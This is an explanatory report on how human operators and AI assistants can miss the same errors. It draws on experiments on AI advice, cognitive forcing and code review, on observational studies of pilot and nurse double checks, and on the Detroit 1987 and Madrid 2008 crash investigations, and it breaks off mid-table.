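Researchers would need many errors to measure an assistant's conditional miss rate, which is the share of the operator's missed errors that the assistant also misses. If a technician misses 5% of errors, a trial with 500 errors would produce only about 25 that she missed. If the assistant missed 16 of those 25, the estimated rate would be 64%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 83%. Trained technicians make few errors in ordinary work, so researchers would have to plant errors in simulated jobs or pool recordings from many sites.

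## Experiments on keeping the two judgements independent

In the study by Shi and colleagues, people's errors overlapped with the AI's much more when the AI had helped them. A plant could try to prevent this by hiding the assistant's answer until the technician has given her own, or by showing her only part of what the assistant found. The experiments on these arrangements all used judgement tasks, in which a person answers a question about a fixed case, such as a photograph of a mole, rather than carrying out a procedure.

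### The hybrid confirmation tree

In the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides the case. At the pump, the technician would record whether the pump was isolated, and the assistant would reach a conclusion without knowing hers. A second technician would come over only if the two conclusions differed.

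Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the tree with ordinary AI advice, where one person sees the AI's recommendation and makes the decision. They used 10 datasets from earlier experiments, with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people on skin cancers, faked videos, hotel reviews and other cases. They took the recorded answers of people who had worked without AI, paired those people in every possible way, and calculated what each pair and the AI would have decided. They didn't test the tree with live teams.

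The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all 10 datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The gains ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points. But it takes a second person's time to break ties, which was necessary in 22% of cases in the book-review dataset and 49% in the one on fake hotel reviews, with the other datasets in between.

The tree's benefit depends heavily on the second person's skill. In five of the datasets, the researchers could sort people by their accuracy without AI. The least accurate third did 17 points better in the tree than with AI advice when someone from the most accurate third broke the ties, but one point worse when the tie-breaker was as weak as they were. A plant that uses the tree should therefore reserve its best technicians for settling disagreements.

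The tree and AI advice differ in what happens when the person and the AI disagree:

| Disagreements | Share of all cases | Advised person ended up right | Tie-breaker was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who received the AI's advice seldom changed their minds, which hurt their accuracy when the AI was right and helped it when the AI was wrong. The tie-breaker had no earlier answer to defend, so they sided with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The tree did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

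### When the AI is wrong

On the cases the AI got wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than advised people and 17.2 points less accurate than people with no AI. On the cases the AI got right, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people. If these differences stayed the same for a worse AI, the tree would lose its advantage over advised people once the AI's accuracy fell below about 53%.

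When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, tie-breakers avoided the AI's mistake only 47% of the time, although they hadn't seen its answer. This is probably because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and the first person happened to get these right.

This weakness matters more at the pump than in the averages, because a missed error there is much worse than a needless stop. In the pump example with a phi of 0.41, the technician and the assistant both miss 318 of 10,000 errors and disagree about another 864. If the second technician broke ties only as well as the people in these datasets, another 414 errors would get through, bringing the total missed to 7.3%, compared with 5% for the first technician alone. A trained technician should do much better. If the second technician missed only 5% of the disputed errors, the total would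 be 3.6%.

Even then, the simpler rule of stopping the job whenever either the technician or the assistant objected would miss fewer errors. Only the 318 that both missed would remain. The tree can't improve on that number, because the second person can only uphold or overrule a correct objection. But the tree would cause fewer needless stops, so a plant might use it for steps where a stop is expensive and an error is easy to repair, though not for the last check before the first bolt.

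Two months earlier, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) had described a compromise in which the designers can set how readily the AI flags a case. An AI that flags more cases sends more of them to the second person and misses fewer errors. If the AI flagged every step, work would continue only after two people had approved each one, which is an ordinary double check with no contribution from the AI.

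### Why agreement can hide a shared error

If the technician and the assistant both read zero from the same stuck gauge, they agree, and nobody calls the second technician.

Agreement between the operator and the assistant is reassuring only if they would probably have disagreed had something been wrong. If both are certain to miss a particular fault, then, leaving false alarms aside, a job with a 1% chance of having that fault still has a 1% chance after both approve it.

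The earlier paper's formal model has the same limit. As the people's and the AI's answers become more alike, the tree can beat both a three-person vote and the AI alone in fewer situations. In six datasets, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a three-person vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six.

The tree therefore addresses only part of one of the four causes of a joint miss. The technician can't defer to an answer she hasn't seen, but she may still check less carefully because she knows the assistant is checking too. The recorded data can't show whether she would, because the people in them didn't know their judgements would later be used in a tree. Separating the two judgements also doesn't help with a wrong isolation sheet or a stuck gauge, and a second technician helps with look-alike valves only if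 the first technician and the assistant disagree about them.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

The tree withholds everything the assistant found, including evidence the technician could have used. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether people do better when they see the evidence but not the AI's conclusion. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, explained its reasoning, and gave a verdict and a confidence score. Online workers then judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate.

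Overall, the AI was right more often than an individual worker (87.7% against 75.1%), but people did better on the 280 sentences that the AI was least sure about, so it makes sense to send those sentences to people. The researchers showed separate groups different parts of the AI's output and compared their accuracy on these 280 sentences.

People who saw only search results and quotations were more accurate than unaided people where the AI's verdict was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%). Where the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0% compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% where the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. A verdict alone did no statistically clear harm, so the over-reliance may come from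 whatever makes the verdict look well founded.

Evidence can be useful even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. The fact-checker might find the right web page but misread it, and a person who reads the quotation can correct the mistake. But Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the verdict was right, not by whether the evidence was good, so their result doesn't show that people can avoid being misled by bad evidence.

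When the AI decided the sentences on which it had high confidence, and groups of people voted on the rest with the evidence available, accuracy reached 91.3%. It was 89.3% when the people voted without the evidence. This is complementarity, but several people had to vote on each difficult sentence.

With practice, the workers had become better fact-checkers by a later round, scoring 82.7% without help. The evidence no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy, and the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no help. A technician with twenty years' experience may likewise gain little from evidence that helps a trainee.

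At the pump, the assistant could show a close-up of the valve's tag next to the valve number on the work order, and the gauge reading with the time it was taken, but no green tick. The technician would have to compare the tag and the number herself, which would take longer than glancing at a tick but make it harder to defer to the assistant. The close-up might also help her tell two similar valves apart. This display wouldn't protect her from a stuck gauge, a wrong work order or a leak the assistant failed to consider.

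### Answering before seeing the advice

A plant may still want the technician to see the assistant's verdict, since it will usually be right. The plant could ask her to commit to her own answer first. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a term from medicine for measures that interrupt a quick judgement and make a person think the case through.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI that was right about the ingredient 75% of the time suggested an answer and explained it. Some workers saw the suggestion at once. Under the forcing designs, workers had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

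| When the AI was wrong | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The three forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse than if they had never seen the wrong suggestion. The designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people answer first over making them wait 30 seconds.

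Forcing also did not improve accuracy across all the questions, which was 57% with it and 56% without. Three of every twelve questions came with wrong advice, so these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the other nine from roughly 72% to 67%. Workers also found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to resist wrong advice better with the designs they liked and trusted less. A plant that chose the assistant its technicians preferred could therefore end up with the one that misleads them most.

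On a stricter measure, which required workers to choose the best replacement as well as the right ingredient to replace, forcing significantly helped only those who enjoy effortful thinking.

Later tests have given mixed results. The literature review in *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which left people to work out the rest, in two experiments on finding shortest routes and correcting text. People given a partial explanation followed wrong suggestions less often than people given none, but more often than people given a full one.

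People who form their own answer first can still be influenced by the AI. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) moved on average about halfway from their first assessment to the AI's, and further under time pressure. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which 27 people had first given an answer that differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer, whether or not the AI was right.

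Answering first can therefore make a mistake harder to correct. In Berger's study, some of the people who received AI advice had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. The advised group kept 80% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, but when they were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. A technician who has just entered "pump A isolated" while standing at pump B may be harder to convince than one who hasn't entered anything.

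The operator should enter the pump gauge's reading before the assistant shows its own. The hand-acknowledged cockpit checklist worked in a similar way. She then has to look at the gauge even if the assistant would have given no warning, which guards against omission errors as well as deference to the assistant. The assistant should also record its reading before it receives hers, but neither precaution helps if the gauge is stuck. The site could require this procedure only at high-stakes steps.

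### Checks that could not have found the fault

These arrangements make people more likely to check for themselves, but people may still check the wrong thing. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this with 36 programmers who reviewed code written by an AI agent. The programmers could run, test and change the code, so the task was closer to real work than judging a photograph.

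Each programmer did six tasks, three in each of two rounds. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, visibly broken for another, and had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks for the third. The researchers had told everyone that those checks covered only basic functions.

The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 79% of the tasks where they failed and rated their confidence, they gave it 4 or 5 out of 5. They hadn't simply stopped checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did something beyond the required automatic check, but many of these extra checks couldn't have exposed the defect:

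| What the programmer did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one extra check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two differently. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal this error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

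In the pump example, asking the assistant "Is the pump isolated?" a second time is a weak check, because the answer will probably be the same whether or not the valve leaks. Opening the drain slightly gives a different result if liquid is still under pressure. A procedure can specify the drain test so that the technician doesn't have to think of it at the right moment.

Supervisors would find it hard to notice a lapse from outside. Programmers were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it, and neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements were a reliable sign of a miss. Time was more informative. Programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 where they didn't. Those who fixed a defect also spent more of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. The researchers learned more by asking people how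 thoroughly they had checked than by asking how sure they were, as long as they compared each answer with that person's usual rating.

A visible failure may restore attention briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after visibly broken code, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference is large, but the smaller group contained only six people. Across all tasks, programmers fixed about the same share of silent defects before seeing broken code (about 39%) as after (40%).

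### Planted errors

If failures make people check more carefully, a plant could introduce some deliberately. The assistant might occasionally report a wrong tag number or pressure to see whether the technician notices, and then correct it. These planted errors are meant to address the route to a joint miss that the tree leaves open, in which the technician checks less carefully because the assistant is nearly always right.

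The evidence that planted errors work is indirect. Dissanayake and colleagues, who weren't testing them as a remedy, showed the programmers between rounds how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects the programmers fixed then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They didn't make extra checks more often, but more of those checks addressed the right risk, and the programmers recognised more of the defects that the checks exposed. One programmer reported suspecting a trap and checking more thoroughly because of the results. But everyone received the feedback, so practice alone could explain some of the improvement.

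Other support comes from training. Manzey and colleagues found that people who had seen an aid fail were less inclined to rely on it without checking. A clinical review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice and that doctors first make their own independent assessment, but it didn't test either.

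How often to plant errors is an open question. If vigilance faded after one correct task, a site would need a planted error before almost every job, and the assistant would be too unreliable to use. If it lasted for weeks, one a month might be enough. Every planted error takes time to investigate, and technicians who expect tricks may start to dismiss correct warnings. They may also get good at spotting planted errors that don't resemble the assistant's real ones.

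A plant can also use planted errors to measure how often the technician misses an error when the assistant is wrong. This rate is rarely available from ordinary records, but a precise estimate would require many planted errors.

A planted error could injure the technician if, for example, she believed a false report of "pressure zero" on a live pump. The assistant would have to withdraw the report before she loosened the first bolt, and the site would need a separate safeguard in case it failed to. On a training rig, the site could go further and list pump B's valve on pump A's isolation sheet, to see whether the technician or the assistant questions a document that both normally take for granted.

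## Observation of checking in cockpits and hospitals

People in experiments usually expect errors because they have agreed to be tested. In daily work, errors are rarer, and people repeat the same check several times a shift while they have other jobs to finish. Researchers have watched pairs of pilots and pairs of nurses check each other's work under these conditions. The pairs often did less than the procedure required, and in the cockpit the other pilot seldom corrected the lapse. These human pairs provide a baseline that any second checker, including an AI assistant, has to improve on.

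### Sixty flights from the spare seat

Ben Berman, an airline pilot and researcher, sat behind the crew on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines between 2005 and 2008. Berman recorded each time a pilot departed from the airline's written procedures, whether anyone corrected it, and what resulted. In *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, Dismukes and Berman (2010) call these departures "deviations" because some were sensible. For example, a pilot who answers air traffic control before making a routine call has deviated but hasn't necessarily made an error.

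| Type of deviation | Number | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Using checklists | 194 | 14% |
| Monitoring the aircraft and the other pilot | 391 | 6% |
| Operating the aircraft | 314 | 35% |
| All | 899 | 18% |

Crews averaged 15 deviations a flight, but each flight offers many chances to deviate. At one airline, crews worked through ten checklists with 197 items in all. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews deviated on well under 1% of opportunities. For checklists, this estimate requires counting several opportunities per item, since 3.2 checklist deviations a flight across 197 items is about 1.6%.

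On the 31 flights that the researchers analysed for consequences, 89% of deviations had no visible effect, while 8.5% put the aircraft in a state that the crew had to notice and correct, such as a wrong speed or a wrongly set system.

Some crews were much more careful than others. About half the flights had at most two checklist deviations, and the rest had between 3 and 13. Crews who deviated more before take-off also tended to deviate more afterwards (correlation 0.54). An average catch rate may therefore be a poor guide to how many errors a particular pair will catch. Two people with the same loose habits are less able to correct each other.

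### Two checks that became one

At these airlines, pilots prepare the aircraft by setting the controls from memory, moving across the panels in a fixed order called a flow. They then read the checklist to verify the most important settings, which gives them a second chance to catch a switch they forgot during the flow.

In 48 of the 194 checklist deviations, the crew skipped all or part of the flow and used the checklist to set the controls, so no second pass verified the settings. Crews also left out items that were in the flow but not on the checklist. For example, one airline's descent flow included a scan of the flight instruments for failure warnings, but its checklist did not. Crews corrected one of the 48 deviations.

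Time pressure probably contributed, and so did the design of the checklists. One checklist repeated nearly everything in the flow, so doing the work twice must have seemed pointless. In *Designing a Better Error Trap*, a shorter account for the industry, Berman and Dismukes (2010) add that many people find it hard to make themselves check something twice within a few minutes. They advise airlines to cut needless repetition, state which items pilots must look at again, and explain why.

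An assistant that reads out each step could have the same effect at the pump. A technician who used to rely on her own knowledge to isolate the pump, and then look at the sheet, may start waiting for the next prompt. The assistant then directs the work instead of checking it. If its procedure lacks a step, she is less likely to add it.

### Looking without seeing

In another 43 cases, a pilot answered a checklist item without looking at it properly. One captain was looking down at his flight bag when the first officer asked about the doors. He answered "Closed", although the panel showed an open cargo door, and the first officer caught the error. Another captain looked straight at an air supply switch and said "On" when it was off.

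Dismukes and Berman suggest that the captain who looked at the switch missed the error because of what he expected to see. A pilot remembers setting a switch a minute ago, and has found it correctly set on hundreds of earlier flights. If he only glances at it, he may perceive the position he expects. The spoken answer can also become so automatic that he gives it without realising that he hasn't looked. Or he may mistake a memory of setting the switch on a previous flight, perhaps only a few hours earlier, for a memory of setting it on this one.

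A glance also usually gives the same result as a careful inspection, because the switch is nearly always set correctly, so a pilot can't tell that the habit of checking carefully is weakening. On this account, long experience of correct settings makes a person more likely to miss a wrong one, even though experience helps people recognise what is wrong in an unfamiliar case.

The researchers describe their explanations as plausible but somewhat speculative. Berman could see which way a pilot's head was turned but not where the pilot was looking, so he may have missed some lapses and recorded some that didn't happen.

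He also saw habits that seemed to help. One first officer pointed at each switch as he called it out, which drew both pilots' attention to it and slowed them down. Another entered a change in the flight computer and waited for the captain to look at it before activating it. Nobody measured how many errors these habits prevented, but they took only seconds.

The wording of a checklist item can make a partial check look complete. For the item "hydraulics", pilots had to look at the pump switches overhead and the pressure gauges in front of them, then answer "Set and checked". Some looked only at the switches. An assistant that asks "Is the pump isolated and depressurised?" invites the same mistake, and would do better to ask about the valve and the gauge separately.

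### When the other pilot says nothing

The other pilot made 63% of the corrections. The pilot who had deviated made 17%, and air traffic controllers and other people made most of the rest. Only 18% of deviations were corrected, so the other pilot corrected about 11% of all deviations.

Pilots may have noticed some of the other 89% of deviations. From his seat, Berman couldn't tell an unnoticed deviation from one that the other pilot noticed and let pass. In earlier simulator research that Dismukes and Berman cite, the pilots' most common reason for not speaking up was that the error was too minor. The next most common was that they hadn't noticed it. Earlier studies reported higher catch rates, 36% on ordinary flights and 63% in a simulator, partly because their observers probably left out many of the small deviations that Berman wrote down.

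Rank also affected how often pilots caught each other's deviations. Monitoring captains caught 27.9% of the deviations made by first officers who were flying, while monitoring first officers caught only 12.1% of those made by captains. An AI assistant can point out an error without the risk of offending a senior colleague, but the technician can overrule it.

The deviations that crews caught were mostly ones with visible results. Crews corrected 14 of 18 wrong entries on the autopilot's control panel and 32 of 62 wrongly set systems, but only one of 113 omitted verifications. A wrong setting may show up on a display or in the way the aircraft flies, whereas an omitted check leaves everything looking normal. An assistant with a timestamped record could help by showing, for example, that nobody has read a gauge since a valve was closed.

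One airline had a few Boeing 737s on which the first officer had to switch the pressurisation system to flight mode after starting the engines. On one of these aircraft, the first officer didn't do this. The crew then went through two checklists that both covered that panel, and neither pilot noticed the error. Berman and Dismukes think he may have fallen back on the procedure for the more common aircraft. If the captain had the same habit, both pilots were prone to miss the same error, and a third checklist might not have helped.

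A demanding moment can also make an error more likely to occur and less likely to be detected. On 11 of the 60 flights, the aircraft was at some point too fast, too high or not properly set up for landing. In eight of these, the crew continued past the point at which the airline required them to break off the approach, though all eight aircraft were under control before touchdown. Berman and Dismukes observe that pilots drop monitoring when flying takes up their attention, so it tends to lapse when it is most needed.

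In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, these cases are hard for both checkers. An assistant isn't distracted by flying, so it might add the most protection in these cases, as long as its sensors still work reliably at that moment.

### Waiting for the chime

The monitoring pilot has to call out "1,000 feet to go" when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, and an automatic chime sounds at about the same point. The most frequent lapse Berman saw was leaving out this call or making it only after the chime, which happened 137 times. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews missed about a third of the 1,000-foot calls.

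A call that follows the chime no longer adds an independent check. If someone has set the autopilot wrongly, the chime may not sound, and a pilot who relies on it has nothing to prompt the call. The researchers suspect that pilots have become complacent because the chime is highly reliable. But pilots have only a few seconds to make the call, often while talking to air traffic control, so skipping it may sometimes have been sensible.

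They doubt that telling pilots to try harder would change much. They suggest studying whether airlines could accept the chime as the prompt and focus on making sure the crew enters the right altitude. A plant could treat its assistant the same way. If technicians will wait for the assistant's prompt before reading the gauge, whatever the rules say, the plant should focus on errors that would stop the prompt from appearing, such as a wrong pump number at the start of the job.

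### Two nurses and one dose

In many hospitals, a second nurse has to check certain medicines before the first nurse gives them. Johanna Westbrook, who studies patient safety at Macquarie University in Australia, wants hospitals to stop requiring this check. Much of her case in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) rests on a study in which her team watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses to over 1,500 children.

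The hospital's policy required an independent double check for nearly 70% of the doses, meaning that each nurse had to verify the medicine without hearing from the other what it should be. Only 1% of the required checks met this standard. In 93%, the nurses shared information as they checked, which researchers call a primed check. For example, a nurse who holds up a syringe and says "five millilitres, as prescribed" tells her colleague what to expect.

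Among doses that required a check, the observers found 72 errors per 100 with a complete double check and 71 per 100 without one. These rates are high partly because they include departures from preparation instructions and hospital policy, as well as wrong drugs and wrong doses. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the plausible range was from 35% lower to 21% higher.

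Westbrook takes this as evidence that double checks, as nurses do them in practice, have no safety benefit. The range is too wide to support such a firm conclusion. Only 231 of the 3,563 doses did not get a complete check, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. It couldn't test independent checks, because the nurses did only 36 of them on these doses.

Double-checking had a better result when nurses could choose whether to do it. Where policy didn't require a double check, nurses did one for about a quarter of doses, and the error rate was 29 per 100 for those doses compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. Nurses may ask for help when they have a specific doubt, which gives the second person something to look for. But they were also more likely to double-check when they weren't multitasking, and that alone could have reduced errors.

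*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation and interviews in children's units, helps to explain why independent checks are so rare. It describes primed checks as "performative at best". Two nurses had to sign, and a quick joint look was a practical way to get both signatures. Some nurses also saw no need for more when they knew the patient and the medicine. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". She would usually be correct, as would a pilot who expects a switch to be on.

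*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of earlier studies, lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles. It warns that a record of a completed check doesn't show whether the second nurse thought independently.

Staff who do a second check may still skip the part that is wrong. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with nurses, doctors and healthcare assistants, staff completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. They checked the dose most often, but only 48% of staff did so.

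*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* distinguishes between errors in steps that a double check skipped and errors in steps that it covered. When the nurses did their double check, 29 errors in ordering or preparing medicines were still correctable, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step containing the error, but both missed it. In the other 15, the check evidently didn't include that step, so a more complete checklist might have helped.

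### Making the second check independent

Westbrook's team has since tested independent checks in a randomised simulation. In each of 41 sessions, two nurses prepared and gave sets of medicines with planted errors. They did this both with a single check and with an independent double check, in random order.

| Planted errors detected | Single check | Independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
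| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

The double check, which added a second nurse, cut the share of missed errors from 33.7% to 22.3%, or by about a third. If each nurse had missed 33.7% of errors independently, both would have missed only about 11%.

Reduced effort accounts for some of the gap. According to Westbrook, nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when they worked in pairs than when they checked alone, which she attributes to social loafing. At that rate, each nurse in a pair would miss about 40% of errors, and both would miss the same error 16% of the time if their failures were independent. The remaining gap, between 16% and 22%, would come from errors that were hard for both. This division is rough because it treats all nurses and both roles in the check as alike.

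Among nurses with less experience, the double check seemed to make things slightly worse. Missing the same errors can't explain this, because two nurses who missed exactly the same ones would still do as well as either of them alone. Either the nurses checked less carefully because someone else was checking too, or the difference is due to chance, which the trial can't rule out.

The experienced pairs came much closer to the result expected from two independent checkers. Alone, these nurses missed 36.8% of errors, so two checking independently would miss 13.5%, while the pairs actually missed 17.5%. Experienced nurses had more to gain from pairing because they did worse alone than their junior colleagues.

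The independent check added about five minutes to each set of medicines, and Westbrook reports that nurses overwhelmingly called it impractical on a busy ward. An assistant might avoid this delay because nobody has to call it away from another patient. But the trial suggests that separate judgements aren't enough if each party works less hard because the other is also checking.

*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) also found a benefit, in an earlier simulation with pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses. Seven of the 21 pairs told to double-check identified the planted errors, compared with two of the 22 pairs told to use a single check, so most pairs in both groups failed.

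Evidence from real wards is still limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found thirteen studies, ten of them observational and of very uneven quality.

Supporters of double checks argue that hospitals should use them selectively and do them properly. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, has published a list of supporting studies, in which second checks detected between 15% and 95% of errors. The lowest figure comes from a 2010 simulation by White and colleagues, in which nurses used a checklist to check another nurse's work. They detected 15% of the cases in which the medicine was going to the wrong patient when the checklist didn't tell them to verify the patient's identity, and 80% when it did.

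That improvement is far larger than the one from adding a second nurse in Westbrook's trial, though the two simulations used different errors. But a specific instruction works only for an error that someone has thought of in advance. A nurse who carefully compares the wristband with the chart won't discover that the doctor prescribed the wrong drug.

Westbrook points out that hospitals have added other safeguards, including bar-code scanning, since double checks spread from the United States in the 1960s. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine's packaging, and a computer compares both with the prescription. Like a sensed item on a cockpit checklist, the scan doesn't depend on what the nurse expects to see. But the check is narrow, since the code on a vial doesn't show how much of the medicine is in the syringe.

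### Errors that nobody counts

Westbrook cites a 2024 study in which Konwinski and colleagues examined an American children's intensive care unit that removed mandatory double checks for high-risk medicines. Errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase in the study, which covered 4,417 children over 40 months.

A before-and-after comparison of this kind can't show what would have happened if the unit had kept the checks. New equipment, different staff or a change in the patients could have hidden an increase in errors. Relying on staff to notice and report errors can cause a worse problem, because removing a check also removes one way to notice them.

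Suppose nurses make 100 medication errors a month. A second check catches 30, and staff later notice 10 of the 70 that reach patients, so the hospital records 40. If the hospital then drops the second check, all 100 errors reach patients, and staff record 14 if they notice the same share as before. Recorded errors fall by nearly two thirds, even though the number reaching patients rises by more than two fifths. Deaths and length of stay can be measured without anyone noticing an error, but most medication errors do too little harm to affect them.

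Direct observation avoids this problem. In Westbrook's ward study, observers recorded each dose without seeing the patient's chart. A reviewer who didn't know whether the dose had been double-checked then compared the record with the chart. An error that both nurses missed still counted if the comparison revealed it. But the reviewer compared each dose with the prescription, so if nurses correctly followed a wrong prescription, like a technician closing the valve listed on an incorrect isolation sheet, it didn't count as an error in giving the medicine.

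On the 60 flights, a deviation was recorded only if Berman saw it. He was sometimes writing when the crew were busiest, and there was only one spare seat, so no second observer could show how much he missed. As an airline pilot, he may also have shared some of the crews' expectations. The pilots and nurses knew that someone was watching, which probably made them more careful than usual. For these reasons, lapses may be more common than these studies found.

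A plant with an AI assistant would have logs of every error that either the technician or the assistant detected, and might try to estimate the rest from those. Biologists have a similar method for counting animals. They catch and mark some, release them, catch a second batch, and use the share of marked animals in it to estimate the whole population. For a joint check, the equivalent estimate is

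total errors = (detected by operator × detected by assistant) / detected by both

In the pump example with a phi of 0.41, the technician detects 9,500 of the 10,000 errors, the assistant detects 9,000 and both detect 8,818. The formula estimates a total of 9,696 errors. The logs contain 9,682 different errors, so the plant would conclude that about 14 were missed by both, when the true number is 318.

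The estimate fails because it assumes that the two checkers fail independently, and whether they do is what the plant needs to find out. The logs also make each checker look more reliable, because they omit every error that both missed. Among recorded errors, the technician appears to miss 1.9% instead of 5%, and the assistant 7% instead of 10%. More months of the same logs would make these figures more precise but no more accurate. To find some of the missing 318, the plant would need a test that depends on neither checker, such as opening the drain on a random sample of pumps that both have approved.

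## What accident investigations show

Accidents reveal some of the errors that both the person and the device missed and that ordinary logs omit. Investigators then use flight recorders, computer logs and interviews to reconstruct each check, and they can often establish which pieces of information a person or device compared.

### Detroit, 1987

Before takeoff, an airliner's crew extends the flaps and slats, movable surfaces along the back and front edges of the wings that provide extra lift at low speed. On 16 August 1987, the crew of Northwest Airlines flight 255 did not extend theirs. Their MD-82 barely climbed, hit a light pole beyond the runway at Detroit and crashed, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground.

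According to the *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the first officer would normally have extended the flaps soon after the aircraft began to taxi, without having to tell the captain. That evening, at about the time he usually did this, he had to listen to a new weather and runway broadcast. He then had to check whether the aircraft was too heavy for the shorter runway they had been given, and the captain missed a turn. By the time they had dealt with this, the aircraft was well past the point where the flaps were always out, and both pilots probably assumed that they were.

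The taxi checklist should have caught the error. Its first item required both pilots to verify the position of the flaps and slats, but neither pilot started the checklist. The NTSB points out that this checklist has no natural cue. Closing the cabin door prompts one checklist and reaching the runway prompts another, but a crew can do the taxi checklist at any time while taxiing. The pilots also missed a hint when the automatic throttle wouldn't engage at first, because they had not made another setting on the same checklist. They corrected that setting during the take-off run and carried on.

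The last safeguard, an automatic warning that should have sounded when the pilots applied take-off power, had no electricity. Investigators worked this out from the cockpit recording. The two pilots' stall alarms ran on separate power supplies and produced an echo when both sounded. The recording had no echo, so one supply was not working, and the take-off warning ran on that same supply.

Investigators traced the warning unit's loss of power to a circuit breaker behind the captain's seat. They couldn't tell whether someone had pulled it, it had tripped, or it was closed but not conducting. The unit had a fault light, but the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1988) explains that designers meant the light to help mechanics decide whether to replace the unit. It indicated faults inside the unit but not a loss of power to it. The first officer had spent about two seconds checking the breaker panels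 before starting the engines, and the breaker may have tripped after that.

Two other Northwest pilots who saw the aircraft on the ground told investigators that its flaps were extended. The flight recorder showed that the flaps were retracted from the gate to the crash. The fading light may have contributed to the pilots' mistake, but they may also have remembered what they expected to see.

Both pilots missed the error because they relied on the first officer's habit, and the captain had no separate prompt to check it. The warning's failure had no known connection to the pilots' miss, although the NTSB couldn't rule out that the crew had pulled the breaker to stop a nuisance alarm. Independent checks can still fail together by coincidence, though rarely. If the power loss was unrelated, that is what happened here, and none of the four routes to a joint miss applies.

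The NTSB named the crew's failure to use the checklist as the probable cause and the failure of the warning system as a contributing factor. The pilots' union objected that the board had given the warning system too little consideration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poor Pilot Procedure Ruled Cause of Crash Fatal to 156*. When two checks fail and either could have prevented the accident, calling one of them the cause is partly a matter of convention.

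### Madrid, 2008

Twenty-one years later, on 20 August 2008, another MD-82 took off with its flaps and slats retracted. Spanair flight 5022 crashed at Madrid's Barajas airport, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. The crew had taxied to the runway earlier that day but turned back because an external temperature probe was overheating. Mechanics dealt with the probe and released the aircraft, and the crew, now late, prepared to depart again.

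*Report A-032/2008* (2011), by Spain's air accident commission (CIAIAC), identifies four occasions when the crew could have set the flaps or noticed the error. The table also includes the automatic warning.

| Safeguard | What should have happened | Why the error passed |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the flaps | The first officer moves the lever after starting the engines | He was used to waiting for the captain's request, which never came |
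| After-start checklist | Both pilots compare the lever with the flap indicator | The captain interrupted before the last item and asked him to request permission to taxi |
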